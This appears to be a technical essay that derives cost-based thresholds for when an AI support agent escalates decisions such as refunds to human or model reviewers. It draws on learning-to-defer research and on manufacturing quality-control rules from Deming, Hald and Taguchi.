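The sample costs $9. It catches about 96% of the bad lots and leads to needless inspection of about 3% of the good ones. If every lot had the same 1.09% defect rate, the sample would be worthless, and the company's cheapest option would be to inspect everything for $300. So to decide whether sampling is worth the money, the company needs to know both the average defect rate and how much it varies. Deming's rule already excludes erratic suppliers by requiring statistical control, so he and Hald disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The practical question is how often a supplier is stable enough for Deming's rule to apply.

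Larger lots also need proportionally less sampling. In Hald's plans, the sample size grows with the logarithm of the lot size, so a lot ten times as large needs only a somewhat larger sample.

Hald acknowledged that few companies used Bayesian plans. Precise information about the costs and the prior distribution was hard to get, the mathematics was difficult, and adequate tables had only recently appeared. He also saw a danger in plans that lead to no inspection, because the company then has no ongoing check on whether its assumptions still hold. A supplier's quality could decline without anyone noticing until the damage appeared later.

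Hald's answer was to keep sampling under plans that minimise average cost. As a safeguard, the plans also fix the probability of accepting a lot at one chosen defect rate, whatever the estimated costs and prior. For large lots, he recommended choosing a rate between those of the good and bad processes and setting the probability of acceptance there at 50%. The risks of accepting a bad lot and rejecting a good one then both approach zero as lots get larger. If a plan instead accepts 10% of bad lots at every lot size, each of those mistakes costs more as lots grow.

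## What does learning-to-defer research derive?

Computer scientists developed their own rule for handing over cases while studying machines that read print. Worn type and noisy equipment make some characters hard to identify, and the machine can guess or reject them and leave them to somebody else. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) sought to minimise the expected loss, given a weight for each possible consequence. Chow also considered minimising the error rate for a fixed rejection rate, which would suit a company that can review only a limited number of cases a day.

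Learning to defer grew out of this work. Its main addition is to account for mistakes by whoever takes the deferred case. Researchers call this person or system the expert, and for a support agent it is the reviewer.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and a rejection costs c. Chow's 1970 rule is to give the most probable answer if its probability is above 1 − c, and otherwise to reject. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) states the rule in this form. Because an error costs 1, c is the review cost as a fraction of the error cost, or c_r/c_e. Chow's rule is therefore the break-even rule, and for refunds it gives the same threshold of 0.90.

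With only two possible answers, the rule has two cutoffs. Let g be the probability that a refund is due. If both kinds of mistake cost $50, the agent should issue the refund when g is above 0.90, decline it when g is below 0.10, and escalate in between.

Charoenphakdee and colleagues point out that a system following Chow's rule doesn't need the exact probability. If the cutoff is 0.80, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. They therefore train classifiers that only determine which side of the cutoff a case falls on. This avoids estimating probabilities, which deep neural networks often do badly. The drawback is that a company has to retrain the classifiers when its review cost changes, because that cost is part of the training.

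### Errors with different costs

Wrongly issuing a refund and wrongly declining one rarely cost the same. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, starts with a table that gives a cost for every combination of decision and truth, and chooses the decision with the lowest expected cost. If correct decisions cost nothing, the agent should issue a refund when g is above

cost of wrongly issuing / (cost of wrongly issuing + cost of wrongly declining)

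Suppose wrongly issuing a refund costs $50 and wrongly declining one costs $30 in lost goodwill. An agent with no reviewer should issue the refund when g is above 50/80 = 0.625. At g = 0.55 it should decline, even though the refund is probably due.

Costs can also differ from case to case within one task. In Elkan's credit card example, a bank loses the full amount of a fraudulent transaction it approves and earns 2% on a legitimate one. Refusing a legitimate transaction costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, and refusing a fraudulent one gains it $20. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 transaction if the chance of fraud is above about 15%, and a $5,000 transaction if it is above about 2.3%. A support agent can likewise calculate each refund's threshold from its amount.

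An easy mistake in such a table is to measure costs from different starting points. Elkan criticises a well-known dataset on German bank loans, whose cost table assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to refusing a bad one. The bank makes no loan in either case, so its cash flow is the same and the two entries should be equal.

A company could make this mistake with escalation by counting the $5 cost of a review only when the agent was right, on the grounds that the review was necessary when the agent was wrong. The threshold would then be c_e/(c_e + c_r) instead of 1 − c_r/c_e. For refunds, this would raise the threshold only slightly, from 0.90 to 0.909. If a review cost $25, the threshold would rise from 0.50 to 0.67.

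Elkan recommends training a classifier on the data as they are and then calculating the best decision from its probabilities. The losses from each decision are used only in that calculation, so they can be changed without retraining the classifier.

### Acting, asking or doing nothing

Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, applied the same reasoning to LookOut, a software assistant for Microsoft Outlook. When the user opened an email, LookOut used a classifier trained on about 1,000 messages to estimate the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked the user, or filled in an appointment.

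Each option has an expected utility that changes in a straight line with the probability, and LookOut chose the option with the highest value. This produces one threshold between doing nothing and asking, and another between asking and acting. For a refund, with losses in place of utilities, the options are:

- issue the refund, with an expected loss of (1 − g) × $50
- decline it, with an expected loss of g × $30
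- ask a reviewer who is always right, at a cost of $5

Declining is cheapest when g is below 5/30, or about 0.17, and issuing is cheapest when g is above 0.90. In between, the agent should ask. If asking cost more than $18.75, it would never be the cheapest option, and Elkan's single threshold of 0.625 would replace the two.

Horvitz expected the costs to change with the situation. An unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the threshold for acting rises. Failing to help does more harm when the user is in a hurry, so the threshold falls. LookOut came with default utilities, but users could enter their own or set the two thresholds directly. Horvitz noted that a threshold set directly still implies some utilities.

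LookOut could also take a smaller action instead of asking the user. If it couldn't work out the time of a meeting, it showed the most relevant week of the calendar. A support agent could open a return without issuing the refund yet.

LookOut asked the users about their own intentions, which they presumably knew. A reviewer deciding a refund can get it wrong.

### From rejecting to deferring

Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every rejection, whatever happens to the case afterwards. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) objected that whoever then decides the case may decide it badly. They imagine a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, but is poor at spotting the kind without pigment. Under a rejection rule, the model passes such cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at them, the model should decide despite its uncertainty. Madras and colleagues replaced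 the fixed penalty with the loss from the expert's decision, and called the result learning to defer.

The escalation threshold then becomes q − c_r/c_e, the formula given earlier for a reviewer who decides the case afresh and is right with probability q. It follows from comparing expected losses, if a reviewer's mistake costs as much as the agent's:

- Acting costs (1 − p)c_e on average.
- Escalating costs c_r for the review, plus (1 − q)c_e on average for the reviewer's mistakes.
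- Escalating is cheaper when c_r + (1 − q)c_e < (1 − p)c_e.
- Dividing by c_e and rearranging gives p < q − c_r/c_e.

For refunds with q = 0.95, the threshold is 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85. An agent that is 88% sure should now act, because acting has an expected cost of $6.00 and escalating costs $5.00 + $2.50 = $7.50. For account changes, the threshold falls from 0.9975 to 0.9475. The review cost hardly affects this threshold, so the choice depends almost entirely on whether the agent or the reviewer is more likely to be right.

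*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) proves this rule for free reviews, where the agent defers whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) gives the general version, which is to defer when the model's expected loss exceeds the expert's by at least the cost of calling the expert. Leaving out that cost can waste money. For example, an agent that is 94% sure of a refund would pass it to a reviewer who is right 95% of the time, spending $5 on the review to reduce the expected loss by 50 cents.

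Madras and colleagues also proved that deferring is equivalent to rejecting if the expert's loss is the same in every case. In the refund example, the reviewer's mistakes add $2.50 to the cost of each review, and Chow's rule with the resulting cost of $7.50 gives 1 − 7.50/50 = 0.85, as before. A company can therefore use Chow's rule with a higher review cost if its reviewers are equally reliable on every case. It needs the newer theory only if q varies.

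### When the reviewer's accuracy varies

Suppose 80% of refund requests are routine and reviewers decide 99% of them correctly. The other 20% involve complicated promotions, and reviewers get only 79% of those right. Their average accuracy is still 95%, but the two kinds of request need different thresholds.

| Request | q | Threshold | Example of p | Cost of acting | Cost of escalating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
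| Routine | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.87 | $6.50 | $5.50 |
| Promotion | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.80 | $10.00 | $15.50 |

With a single threshold of 0.85, based on the average, the agent gets both examples wrong. It acts on the routine request and escalates the one about the promotion.

Some systems pass difficult cases from a small model to a larger one. According to *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023), using only the small model's confidence to decide when to do this amounts to assuming that the larger model is equally likely to be wrong on every case. That assumption is especially doubtful for specialists, who are chosen because they are better at some cases than others.

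Reviewers may also have information that the agent lacks, for example because they can phone the customer. The agent then has to predict, without seeing this information, when it would help, which Mozannar and Sontag describe as the hard part.

An average can also hide differences between groups of people. Mozannar and Sontag tested systems that flag hate speech and offensive language in tweets, and measured how much more often each system wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English than other tweets. The gap was 0.226 for a classifier on its own and 0.03 for a simulated expert who was equally accurate on both groups. When the system sent each tweet to whichever of the two was more confident, the gap grew to 0.449, so combining a classifier with a fair reviewer can make the overall result less fair.

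### Training a system to defer

The formula needs p and q for each new case, and a system has to learn from past cases how to compare them. The deferral loss is what the company wants the system to minimise. For a single case it is:

- 0 if the agent acts and is right
- c_e if the agent acts and is wrong
- c_r if the agent escalates and the reviewer is right
- c_r + c_e if the agent escalates and the reviewer is wrong

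Researchers usually divide all costs by c_e, so that an agent's error costs 1. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) then gives the expert's cost as β, a fixed fee for each query, plus α if the expert is wrong. For refunds, β is 5/50 = 0.10, and α is 1 if a reviewer's mistake costs as much as the agent's.

Neural networks learn through small adjustments to their parameters, each in the direction that reduces the loss. This does not work with the deferral loss, because a tiny adjustment usually changes no decisions, and the loss stays constant until a decision flips, when it jumps. Searching for the best combination of decisions another way is computationally infeasible for most kinds of model.

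Researchers therefore train on a surrogate loss, a smooth function that stands in for the real one. Mozannar and Sontag built theirs by treating escalation as one more possible answer. A refund model would have three outputs (issue, decline and escalate), whose values add up to 1. Training always increases the output for the correct answer, and it increases the output for "escalate" only on past cases that the reviewer got right. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the outputs become proportional to the probability of each answer and to q. If g is 0.80 and q is 0.95, they are

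- issue: 0.80/1.95 = 0.41
- decline: 0.20/1.95 = 0.10
- escalate: 0.95/1.95 = 0.49

The largest output is "escalate", which is the right choice when reviews are free.

A surrogate is useful only if minimising it also minimises the real loss, and researchers call guarantees of this kind consistency. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025), in *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing*, distinguish three:

- **Bayes-consistency:** as the surrogate loss approaches its lowest possible value, so does the deferral loss. This assumes that training can choose among all possible functions.
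- **Realizable H-consistency:** if some model in the family H that the engineers are using has a deferral loss of zero, minimising the surrogate within that family finds such a model.
- **An H-consistency bound:** the excess surrogate loss puts a limit on the excess deferral loss for that family, even before training reaches the minimum.

Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate was the first Bayes-consistent one for problems with more than two answers, but later work showed that it is not realizable H-consistent. The 2024 paper on loss functions achieved all three guarantees for a single expert. The realizable guarantee has little practical value when reviews cost money, because the deferral loss can then be zero only if the model never makes a mistake and never escalates.

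None of these guarantees covers whether the costs are correct. If a company enters $50 for an error that costs $500, a consistent method will lead it towards the wrong threshold.

### Joint training or a rule added afterwards

Mozannar and Sontag recommend training the classifier and the deferral rule together, so that a classifier with limited capacity can concentrate on the cases the expert finds difficult. They tested this on artificial data with two groups, and the expert was as accurate as possible on one of them. Over 200 trials with simple linear models, joint training averaged 6.4 percentage points higher accuracy than training separate models for the classifier and the expert and comparing their confidence. The gain appeared only when training ignored the correct answer on cases the expert got right.

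Joint training had a smaller advantage with more capable models. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, it beat comparing confidences by about one percentage point, but with only 2,000 training images it scored 70.1% against 62.3%. On the tweets, with a simulated expert who was more accurate for one group than for the other, it scored 92.9% against 92.4%.

Many support agents run on a large language model that the company using it can't retrain, so the company needs a deferral rule that works with the model as it is. Researchers call this post-hoc or two-stage deferral. The company then can't train the model to specialise in cases the reviewer handles poorly. For refunds, that loss is probably modest, because a large language model is far less limited than the linear models in the artificial test.

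To build such a rule, the company can collect past cases for which it knows the agent's proposal, a reviewer's independent decision and the correct outcome. Suppose 1,000 refunds look like this:

| | Reviewer right | Reviewer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agent right | 840 | 40 |
| Agent wrong | 110 | 10 |

The agent is right 88% of the time and the reviewer 95%. *Learning to Defer for Causal Discovery with Imperfect Experts* (2025) shows that with one expert and free reviews, the choice between the two matters only when exactly one of them is right. There are 150 such cases here, and the task is to predict from a request's features whether the agent or the reviewer will be right.

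When each review costs $5, the other 850 cases matter too, because escalating them wastes that money. Reviewing all 1,000 refunds would prevent 110 errors and introduce 40, which would save 70 × $50 = $3,500 but cost $5,000. The agent should therefore escalate only the kinds of request for which the reviewer's advantage, q − p, exceeds $5/$50, or 10 percentage points.

This works only if the available data help predict where the reviewer does better. According to the 2023 paper on cascades, a learned rule may do no better than an ordinary confidence threshold if the larger model's performance is hard to predict from the small model's outputs.

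Soen and colleagues work on the post-hoc problem because retraining a large model can be prohibitively expensive. Their method scores each case by comparing how typical it is of the cases the model handles well with how typical it is of those the expert handles well. In their experiments it performed competitively and was more robust than other methods when they corrupted the data in various ways. A company can change how often its agent defers by moving the cutoff on this score, without retraining. But the cutoff isn't in dollars, so the company has to find the value that matches its costs. Separate estimates of p and q are more convenient for an agent whose costs change often. If the cost of a refund review rose from $5 to $8, the threshold would fall from 0.85 to 0.95 − 0.16 = 0.79, without any training.

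### Several reviewers

With several reviewers, the agent compares its own expected loss with each reviewer's review cost plus expected error cost, and chooses the option with the lowest total. Suppose the company has three options.

| Reviewer | Review cost | q | Expected cost, refund | Expected cost, account change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model | $0.20 | 0.90 | $5.20 | $200.20 |
| Support staff | $5 | 0.95 | $7.50 | $105.00 |
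| Fraud specialist | $20 | 0.99 | $20.50 | $40.00 |

Refunds should go to the larger model when the agent's p is below about 0.896. This threshold is higher than the 0.85 for support staff because the larger model costs less to consult, so it is worth consulting more often. Account changes should go to the fraud specialist when p is below 0.98. The support staff, previously the only reviewers, now get neither task. In practice each q would vary with the case, and some refunds would still go to the support staff.

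Training for several experts is harder than the rule suggests. In *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) examined five surrogate losses that score answers and experts on one shared scale, and found faults that can persist even in consistent methods. When Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate is extended to several experts, a training case that three experts get right has four times the weight of one they all get wrong. Adding near-identical reviewers therefore distorts training, although it doesn't change the best decision. Another method rewards only the highest-scoring expert who was right and lowers the scores of any others who were also right. This can suppress a specialist who is seldom needed but valuable in suitable cases.

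Montreuil and colleagues avoid this by estimating each expert's accuracy separately from the answer probabilities. In controlled tests on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, their method beat the extended surrogate in all 36 matched comparisons. It suits the cost-based rule because it is designed to estimate the rule's inputs, a probability for each answer and a q for each reviewer.

### Reviewers who change over time

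Staff work in shifts, tire and leave, and companies replace their models. Most earlier methods assume a fixed group of experts and learn from a fixed set of past cases. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) develops a method that learns as cases arrive, while the available experts change and their accuracy drifts.

The system also learns less from each case, because it finds out only whether the decision-maker it chose, either the agent or one of the experts, was right. To learn about the other options, it occasionally picks one at random. This may be tolerable for small refunds, but a random account change could cost $2,000, so a company would want to randomize only the choice of reviewer.

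Dang and colleagues measure success by regret, which is the system's total loss minus that of the best fixed strategy in hindsight. They prove, for linear models and under some technical conditions, that regret over T cases grows no faster than T^(2/3). The bound on average regret per case therefore falls tenfold when the number of cases rises a thousandfold. Under a further condition, the bound on total regret improves to the order of the square root of T.

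### Costs as an input

Almost all of this research takes the costs as given. The abstract of Chow's 1957 paper describes the weights as "preassigned", and *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (Mao, 2025) refers to a pre-defined cost of abstaining. Elkan explains how to keep a cost table coherent, but not how to find the numbers in it, though Horvitz does let users supply their own. Mao and colleagues call the choice of cost "highly flexible" and note that a common choice is the expert's classification error, which treats all mistakes as equally bad and assigns no cost to review.

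Rescaling for mathematical convenience can also shift costs. Dang and colleagues include a query fee, but they divide the expert's total cost by 1 + β so that it can't exceed 1, while leaving the cost of the model's mistakes at 1. This changes the threshold from q − β to q/(1 + β). For refunds the change is slight, from 0.85 to 0.864. If a review cost half as much as an error, the threshold would rise from 0.45 to 0.63, and the agent would escalate far too often. A company that uses the method with real prices should rescale both costs by the same factor.

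The choice of costs can even change which method looks best. In another of Mozannar and Sontag's experiments, the expert was a simulated human annotator who labelled 95.2% of images correctly. Their best joint method reached 96.3% accuracy and sent 48% of the images to the expert. A method that compared the model's confidence with the expert's reached 95.1% and sent only 21%. The joint method was more accurate, but the experiment assigned no cost to the expert's time.

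| Method | Errors per 1,000 | Reviews per 1,000 | Cost at refund prices | Cost at account-change prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 37 | 483 | about $4,270 | about $76,600 |
| Comparing confidences | 49 | 205 | about $3,480 | about $99,200 |

At refund prices, the joint method costs more than the other method and becomes cheaper only when an error costs more than about 23 times as much as a review. Training it with a fee of 0.10 per review would presumably have made it defer less often and could have changed the result.

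## Can a manufacturing tolerance be translated into an escalation threshold?

Taguchi's tolerance, Deming's inspection rule and the break-even rule for escalation all depend on the condition that a remedy is worth using when the expected loss without it is larger than its cost.

| Rule | What the decision-maker knows | Remedy and its cost | Expected loss without the remedy | Pay for the remedy when |
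|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taguchi's tolerance | Deviation of one product, y − m | Adjustment, A_f | A_c × ((y − m)/Δ_c)² | ((y − m)/Δ_c)² > A_f/A_c |
| Deming's all-or-none rule | Average fraction defective, f | Inspection, c_i | f × c_a | f > c_i/c_a |
| Break-even rule | Probability that one action is right, p | Review, c_r | (1 − p) × c_e | 1 − p > c_r/c_e |

Here A_c is the loss at the customer's limit, Δ_c is the distance from the target to that limit, and c_a is the cost of accepting a defective part. In every row, the last column compares a measure of risk with the ratio of the remedy's cost to the full loss.

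A television 4 volts off target is a fifth of the way to the customer's limit, so it causes (1/5)² = 4% of the $150 loss, or $6. An agent with a 4% chance of making a $150 mistake also has an expected loss of $6. Adjusting the television or escalating the agent's decision is therefore worthwhile if it costs at most $6. Taguchi's tolerance formula contains a square root only because he assumed that loss grows with the square of the deviation. The escalation threshold doesn't need one because expected loss is proportional to the probability of error.

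A manufacturing tolerance and an escalation threshold both require a remedy that costs less than the full loss. *Off-Line Quality Control, Parameter Design and The Taguchi Method* derives the factory's tolerance by setting the repair cost equal to the quality loss, and it assumes that repairs meet this condition. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju assume the same of human labour. If a review costs more than an error, the ratio c_r/c_e is above 1, and no error probability is high enough to justify escalating.

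All three rules also assume that the remedy is perfect. The correction for this from learning to defer applies to factories too. Suppose adjusted televisions still vary around the target with a standard deviation of 2 volts. The remaining loss averages 0.375 × 2² = $1.50, which raises the total cost of an adjustment from $6 to $7.50 and widens the tolerance from 4 volts to about 4.5. Allowing for reviewers' mistakes lowers the refund threshold from 0.90 to 0.85 for the same reason.

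The translations that follow come from neither literature, although published theorems support some of the steps.

### Two ways to get a refund wrong

Suppose wrongly issuing a refund costs $50, and wrongly refusing one costs $200 because a loyal customer may leave. (The earlier figure of $30 covered only some lost goodwill.) A review costs $5, and the reviewer is always right. As before, g is the probability that a refund is due.

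As in the earlier choice between issuing, declining and asking, the agent should escalate when the probability that a refund is warranted falls between two cutoffs. The upper cutoff stays at 1 − 5/50 = 0.90, but the lower one is now 5/200 = 0.025. The agent therefore has to be 90% sure before issuing a refund and 97.5% sure before refusing one.

The band narrows as reviews become more expensive. If a review costs $20, the band runs from 0.10 to 0.60. At $40, its edges meet at g = 0.20, where issuing and refusing both have an expected loss of $40. If a review costs more than $40, the agent should never escalate, and Elkan's single threshold, here 0.20, applies. For error costs a and b, the band vanishes when a review costs more than ab/(a + b).

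A factory with unequal losses on the two sides of its target also sets a tighter limit on the side with the greater loss. In the earlier television example, a set that ran too high caused four times the loss of one that ran too low, so its tolerance was half as wide. A wrong refusal here costs four times as much as a wrong refund, so the agent may accept only a quarter of the error probability when refusing, 2.5% instead of 10%. The agent's limit shrinks more because it is inversely proportional to the loss itself, while the factory's tolerance is inversely proportional to the square root of the loss.

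The cases that need intervention also lie in opposite places. A factory has one target in the middle and corrects products that fall too far to either side, whereas a refund has two safe ends, g = 0 and g = 1, with the doubtful cases between them. Under a quadratic loss, a television far enough off target is always worth adjusting. But the expected loss on a refund never exceeds $40 if the agent picks the action with the lower expected loss, so the escalation band can disappear.

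*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) uses two thresholds of this kind for a system that predicts whether the Columbia River is too warm for salmon. In the paper's illustrative scenario, the loss from a missed warm day equals that of 100 reviews, and the loss from a false alarm equals that of three. The system therefore needs separate error thresholds for its two predictions. It should escalate a prediction of safe water if the chance of error is above 1%, and a prediction of warm water only if that chance is above 33.3%.

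Using the correct thresholds did not guarantee a lower loss. Yu and colleagues trained a model to estimate the risk of error from six kinds of signal. It ranked the errors slightly better than ordinary confidence did, but the resulting policy had a loss equivalent to 0.567 reviews a day, compared with 0.416 for Chow's rule. They point out that the model had to estimate risks near 1% from only 1,195 training examples, of which about 98 were errors. The refund agent would need similar precision to apply its lower cutoff of 0.025.

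Unequal costs also change how much a reviewer's mistakes matter. Yu and colleagues assume that the reviewer is equally likely to err whatever the truth is, and they assign a different cost to each kind of mistake. If reviewers are right 95% of the time, escalating a refund costs $5 + 0.05 × [200g + 50(1 − g)], and the escalation band narrows to about 0.04 to 0.74. At g = 0.80, issuing the refund has an expected loss of $10, while escalating costs $13.50, mostly because the reviewer might refuse a refund that is due.

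### Mistakes that come in sizes

Suppose the support agent also quotes prices for repairs. A quote that is $100 off costs the company $200, and a review costs $5. With a quadratic loss, k = 200/100² = $0.02 per squared dollar. If the agent could measure its error as a factory measures a voltage, its tolerance would be 100 × √(5/200), or about $15.80. But the agent can only predict how far off a quote is likely to be, because if it could measure the error, it would correct the quote.

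Let σ be the standard deviation of the error on a particular quote, given what the agent knows.

- The expected loss is k × (σ² + bias²), where the bias is the average error on quotes of this kind.
- If the estimate is unbiased, this is kσ².
- Escalating is cheaper when kσ² > c_r.
- The agent should therefore escalate when σ > √(c_r/k) = √(5/0.02), or about $15.80.

The tolerance is the same number as before, but it now applies to the agent's uncertainty.

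*Regression with reject option and application to kNN* (Denis, Hebiri and Zaoui, 2020) proves the corresponding rule for squared error. The best system predicts the expected value unless the variance exceeds the penalty for abstaining, in which case it abstains. For the repair quotes, that penalty is c_r/k = 250 squared dollars. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) extends the rule to penalties that differ from case to case.

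Denis and colleagues prefer to fix the share of cases the system hands over, because they find the cost of a handover difficult to interpret and setting one does not limit the number of reviews. Cheng and colleagues think the cost is easier to specify than the share. Taguchi's k makes the cost easy to interpret by expressing it in dollars per review and dollars of damage, but it doesn't help a company whose reviewers have time for only 50 quotes a day.

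The agent also needs a value for σ. *Rejection via Learning Density Ratios* (2024) notes that numerical predictions have no clear equivalent of a confidence score unless the model explicitly outputs probabilities. Denis and colleagues fit one model to predict the value and a second to predict the first model's squared error. A company could do this with past quotes if it later learned the right prices.

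Some large errors are better handled by improving the estimates than by reviewing them. Suppose the agent's quotes for one kind of repair average $12 too low, with a standard deviation (σ) of $12. The expected loss is 0.02 × (144 + 144) = $5.76, so the agent should escalate even though σ is below the tolerance. If the company adds $12 to these quotes, the loss falls to $2.88 and the review is no longer worthwhile. *When No-Rejection Learning is Consistent for Regression with Rejection* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) warns that training a predictor and its deferral rule together can hide such cases, because the predictor stops learning from them once the system hands them over. The paper recommends training the predictor on all the data first.

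The shape of the loss matters as much here as in a factory. We assume in each row below that the errors follow a bell curve. In the first two rows, a quote that is off by $100 costs $200.

| Shape of the loss | Escalate when σ is above |
|---|---|
| Linear, $2 for each dollar of error | about $3.10 |
| Quadratic | about $15.80 |
| Pass/fail, $200 if the quote is more than $100 off | about $44.60 |

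The pass/fail row uses the same break-even rule. If p is the probability that the quote is within $100 of the right price, the agent should escalate when p is below 1 − 5/200 = 0.975.

### When the estimate itself should move

If errors in one direction cost more, the agent should adjust the quote before deciding whether to escalate it. Suppose each dollar too low costs the company $1, because it has to honour the quote, and each dollar too high costs an average of 25 cents in lost business. *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss* (Christoffersen and Diebold, 1997) shows that for linear losses like these, the best estimate is a quantile of the possible values. Here the quantile is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.80, so the agent should choose a quote with an 80% chance of being at or above the right price.

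If the price is normally distributed with a standard deviation of $12, the quote with the lowest expected loss is about $10 above the expected price. Its expected loss is $4.20, compared with $5.98 for quoting the expected price. A review costs $5, so an agent that considered only the expected price would escalate when raising its quote would cost less.

The correct shift grows with the uncertainty. If the company added $10 to every quote, a routine quote with σ = $2 would have an expected loss of about $2.50, compared with $1.00 if the company quoted the expected price. The correct shift for that quote is about $1.70, which gives an expected loss of $0.70. Christoffersen and Diebold also found that a fixed adjustment can do worse than none when uncertainty is low.

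Manufacturers shift their process averages for the same reason. Li (2002), in *Unbalanced Tolerance Design and Manufacturing Setting with Asymmetrical Linear Loss Function*, finds that when the tolerances are unequal, the average should sit slightly away from the nominal value. Like the agent, some factories lack a direct measurement. *Setup adjustment for discrete part manufacturing processes* deals with machines whose setup errors nobody can observe directly, because the parts vary and the measurements contain errors. Its adjustment rule adds a deliberate bias so that the process approaches its best setting from the side where errors cost less.

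### What each tradition contributes

Suppose the agent prepares 1,000 repair quotes. The standard deviation of the error is $5 for 700 of them, $30 for 200 and $60 for 100. If the errors are unbiased and the quadratic loss is correct, the expected costs are as follows.

| Rule | Cost of 1,000 quotes |
|---|---|
| Never escalate | $11,150 |
| Compare the average loss with the review cost, as Deming did, and so review everything | $5,000 |
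| Decide case by case, counting only quotes more than $100 off as errors | $4,450 |
| Decide case by case with the quadratic loss | $1,850 |

The third rule escalates only the 100 least certain quotes. It assigns almost no loss to the 200 quotes with a standard deviation of $30 because they are rarely more than $100 off, yet each has an expected loss of $18. The second rule measures the loss from errors correctly, but it costs $3,500 in reviews of quotes that are nearly always close.

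Quality engineering's main contribution is Taguchi's method of pricing each error by its size. Research on deferring numerical predictions often uses squared error too, but usually as a standard measure of accuracy. Cheng and colleagues chose it because it is the most widely used loss for such predictions. A company that adopts the same loss without estimating k, which converts squared error into a cost, has not yet put a price on its errors.

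Learning to defer adds predictions for individual cases and an allowance for the expert's mistakes. If reviewers' own quotes are unbiased and have a standard deviation of $10, their errors cost an average of $2 a quote, and the agent's tolerance rises from $15.80 to about $18.70. Mao extends the theory for numerical predictions to several experts, costs that vary by case, and any loss with an upper limit. A company could therefore use existing training methods with a capped loss based on its own accounts.

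### Where the analogy breaks down

Maghsoodloo and colleagues define Taguchi's loss for measurable, continuous characteristics, but many of an agent's actions have no deviation to measure. An account change gives control either to the owner or to a thief, so it can't be slightly wrong. If a company rated an agent's replies out of ten and squared the shortfall, it would be assuming that a reply four points short does four times the damage of one two points short, which it would have no reason to believe. For such actions, the break-even rule with p and an error cost is the safer translation.

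Ratings can also vary more between reviewers than a factory would accept between operators of a gauge used to set tolerances. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) studied 2,611 job interviews that an AI agent conducted between March and August 2026. Two reviewers who scored the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations, while the agent improved by only 0.53 over the whole period. When the stricter reviewer joined, the raw scores levelled off even though the agent was improving.

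Stability is a bigger problem. Deming's rule requires a process in statistical control, and the theorems of Li and colleagues assume independent cases from a single distribution. But the interviewing agent's reliability changed even between logged updates. Zhang and Esposito estimate that after about five weeks, the uncertainty about its current reliability is as large as the biggest change they saw around an update. The estimate is imprecise and rests on a few abrupt changes, but it suggests that a company can't set a threshold once and leave it.

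Quality engineering does have a way to decide how often to check. Zhang and Esposito adapt the economics of control charts, which factories use to detect changes in a process, to derive an approximate interval of √(2C/D) weeks between evaluations. C is the cost of an evaluation, and D is the amount that each week of drift adds to the expected weekly loss. If an evaluation costs $2,000 and D is $40, the company should evaluate the agent every ten weeks. The formula applies when sampling error is small compared with the drift between evaluations.

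New kinds of cases also cause problems. When Yu and colleagues applied their river system to ten other stations, a detector flagged every case as unlike the training data, and the system sent them all to review. This policy had the lowest loss at eight stations, but only if reviewers were perfect and had unlimited time. Unlike resistors, which don't change when a factory moves its limits, an agent's customers can also react to its threshold. For example, a fraudster may learn which requests the agent approves without asking.

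Errors can also be correlated. An agent that misreads a new refund policy may get every request under it wrong. Suppose 1,000 refunds depend on one reading of the policy, and the agent is 95% sure that reading is correct. The expected loss is $2,500, the same as for 1,000 unrelated refunds at p = 0.95. But with unrelated refunds, the company would expect about 50 mistakes and rarely see more than 70, while the shared reading gives it a 5% chance of getting all 1,000 wrong and losing $50,000.

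Under the break-even rule, the agent acts on each of these refunds because the expected loss of $2.50 is less than the $5 cost of a review. Yet one review that settled what the policy means would prevent the whole $2,500 expected loss. The rule leaves this out because it counts only the benefit to the case being reviewed. Hald's sampling plans address the same problem in factories, where inspecting a few parts can reveal that a whole batch is bad. A company could do the same by having the agent escalate the first few cases under any new policy, even when p is above the threshold.

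## What if the agent's confidence is wrong?

The refund threshold of 0.90 minimises expected cost only if the agent's confidence matches the true p. Suppose the agent is overconfident by 5 percentage points and reports 0.90 when p is 0.85. It then acts on every refund whose p is at least 0.85. At p = 0.85, acting costs 0.15 × $50 = $7.50 on average, while a review costs $5.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias in either direction raises the expected cost, and that a larger bias raises it further. The waste on a single mishandled case is the error cost multiplied by the distance between p and the correct threshold, here $50 × 0.05 = $2.50. A larger bias also affects more cases. Suppose 1,000 refunds have values of p spread evenly between 0.80 and 1:

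- If the agent is overconfident by 5 points, it acts on 250 refunds that it should escalate. The average waste is $1.25 each, or about $310 in total.
- If it is overconfident by 10 points, it acts on 500 such refunds. The average waste is $2.50 each, or $1,250 in total.

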